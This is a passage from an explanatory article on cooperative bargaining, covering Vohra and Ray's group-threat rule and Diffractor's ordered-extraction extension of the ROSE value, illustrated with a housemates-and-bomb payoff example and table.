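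Player 1's option of working with player 3 has no effect here, because it would give each of them only 3. If players 1 and 2 could earn only 10 together, their threat to leave would have no effect either, and everyone would get 5. The Shapley value would still give players 1 and 2 more than player 3, with payoffs of about 7.67, 4.67 and 2.67. Vohra and Ray describe their rule as a pragmatic form of equality, in which the players divide the total as equally as they can without causing any group to leave.

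The rule can nevertheless treat identical players differently. If every pair could earn 12, two players would get 6 and the third would get 3. Every pair would include somebody with 6, who wouldn't gain from leaving to split 12 equally. This division keeps all three together, which an equal division wouldn't do, but the rule doesn't determine who gets 3.

Vohra and Ray derive their rule from versions of Nash's conditions and a new one, the expansion axiom. Suppose only two outcomes are available, no group blocks either, and the rule accepts the first. Under the axiom, there must be a way to multiply each player's payoffs in both outcomes by a factor above 1, leaving the threats unchanged, so that the rule still accepts the first. Vohra and Ray consider this axiom weak, but their result depends on it, because they construct another rule that satisfies all the other conditions and adds part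 of the group threats to the starting point. Someone who thinks a strong group deserves more even when its threat to leave isn't credible could therefore reject the expansion axiom.

Vohra and Ray prove that an efficient agreement always exists when players can pay each other, groups don't affect each other's earnings, and two further conditions hold. The players' relative bargaining weights must be the same in every group, and all the players together must earn at least as much as any two separate groups could. They don't know whether the second condition is necessary. The result doesn't extend to every game without payments, or to cases like the pollution example. Their theory also considers only groups that break away from a larger group, not members who leave to join outsiders.

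### A bomb that nobody wants on their side

Combining the two-player ROSE value with the Shapley formula can leave a player in a larger game with less than it can guarantee itself. This method treats each group and everyone outside it as two large players, uses the ROSE value to measure the group's worth, and then applies the Shapley formula. It seems natural because the two-player ROSE value gives players no reward for simple threats to destroy each other's payoffs.

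Diffractor found this problem with an example in which two housemates, Fay and Gus, each get 10 if a bomb in their house doesn't explode. The bomb counts as a player and gets −1 if it doesn't explode. If it explodes, all three get 0, so the best total is 19. The bomb can guarantee itself 0 by exploding, so Fay and Gus must give it 1 to prevent that.

The trouble arises when the bomb joins after one housemate and before the other. If Fay joins first, the bomb starts on Gus's side. Gus and the bomb get 9 between them if it doesn't explode, which leaves Fay's side worth 10. When the bomb joins Fay, her side's total includes its loss of 1, while Gus gets his full 10. Her side's worth falls from 10 to 9, so the formula gives the bomb −1 for joining.

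The table compares this method with Diffractor's later definition, which also accounts for the order in which players move. Swapping Fay and Gus gives the other three orders.

| Order | Groups as two large players (bomb, Fay, Gus) | Ordered extraction (bomb, Fay, Gus) |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb, Fay, Gus | 0, 9, 10 | 0, 9, 10 |
| Fay, bomb, Gus | −1, 10, 10 | 0, 9, 10 |
| Fay, Gus, bomb | 0, 10, 9 | 0, 10, 9 |
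| Average over all six orders | −⅓, 9⅔, 9⅔ | 0, 9½, 9½ |

Under the first method, Fay and Gus give the bomb only two thirds of a unit, which isn't enough, so the bomb explodes and they lose everything. The problem gets worse with more housemates. With nine, the bomb's value is −0.8, because it gets −1 in every order unless it comes first or last.

Under ordered extraction, the players commit to their actions one after another. Let V(a:b) be the worth of the players from position a to position b, once everyone before b has committed. If b is the last player, V(a:b) is the largest total payoff that b's action can give to players a to b. Otherwise,

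V(a:b) = max [V(a:b+1) − V(b+1:b+1)],

where the maximum runs over player b's actions. The subtracted term is what the next player could get for itself, so it is also what the group must pay that player to join. Player b receives the largest possible V(1:b) minus the largest possible V(1:b−1), where the earlier players' actions can vary too. The ROSE value is the average over all orders.

When the order is Fay, bomb, Gus, the bomb could still explode after Fay has committed, so Fay must give it 1 and keeps 9. The bomb has the same power when it comes first or last, so it gets 0 in every order. Fay and Gus each give up half a unit on average.

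Diffractor proved that the new definition always distributes the largest total and gives each player at least what it can guarantee alone. It still ignores unconditional threats to destroy other players' payoffs. But no player can get more than its highest payoff in the original game, so the official who approves building projects, whose direct payoff is always 0, would get nothing. This removes the reward for demanding bribes, but an honest helper who gains nothing directly from helping would also get nothing.

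No one has proved that this is the only acceptable way to extend the ROSE value to more players. Diffractor's guarantee protects only individual players, and if every pair could earn 12 out of a total of 15, no division of the 15 could satisfy every pair. The definition assumes that players who have already committed randomise independently, because Diffractor couldn't prove the upper limit on payoffs when their choices are correlated. It is also unclear how to calculate the values efficiently, since ten players can move in more than 3.6 million orders. A program could estimate the average from a random sample of orders, but it would still need a quick way to find the result for each one.

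If two players prefer different ROSE solutions, each can protect what it considers fair by sometimes refusing the other's proposal. Diffractor is unsure how to extend this approach to three or more players, where refusing a proposal to penalise one player for demanding too much can also hurt another who made no unfair demand.
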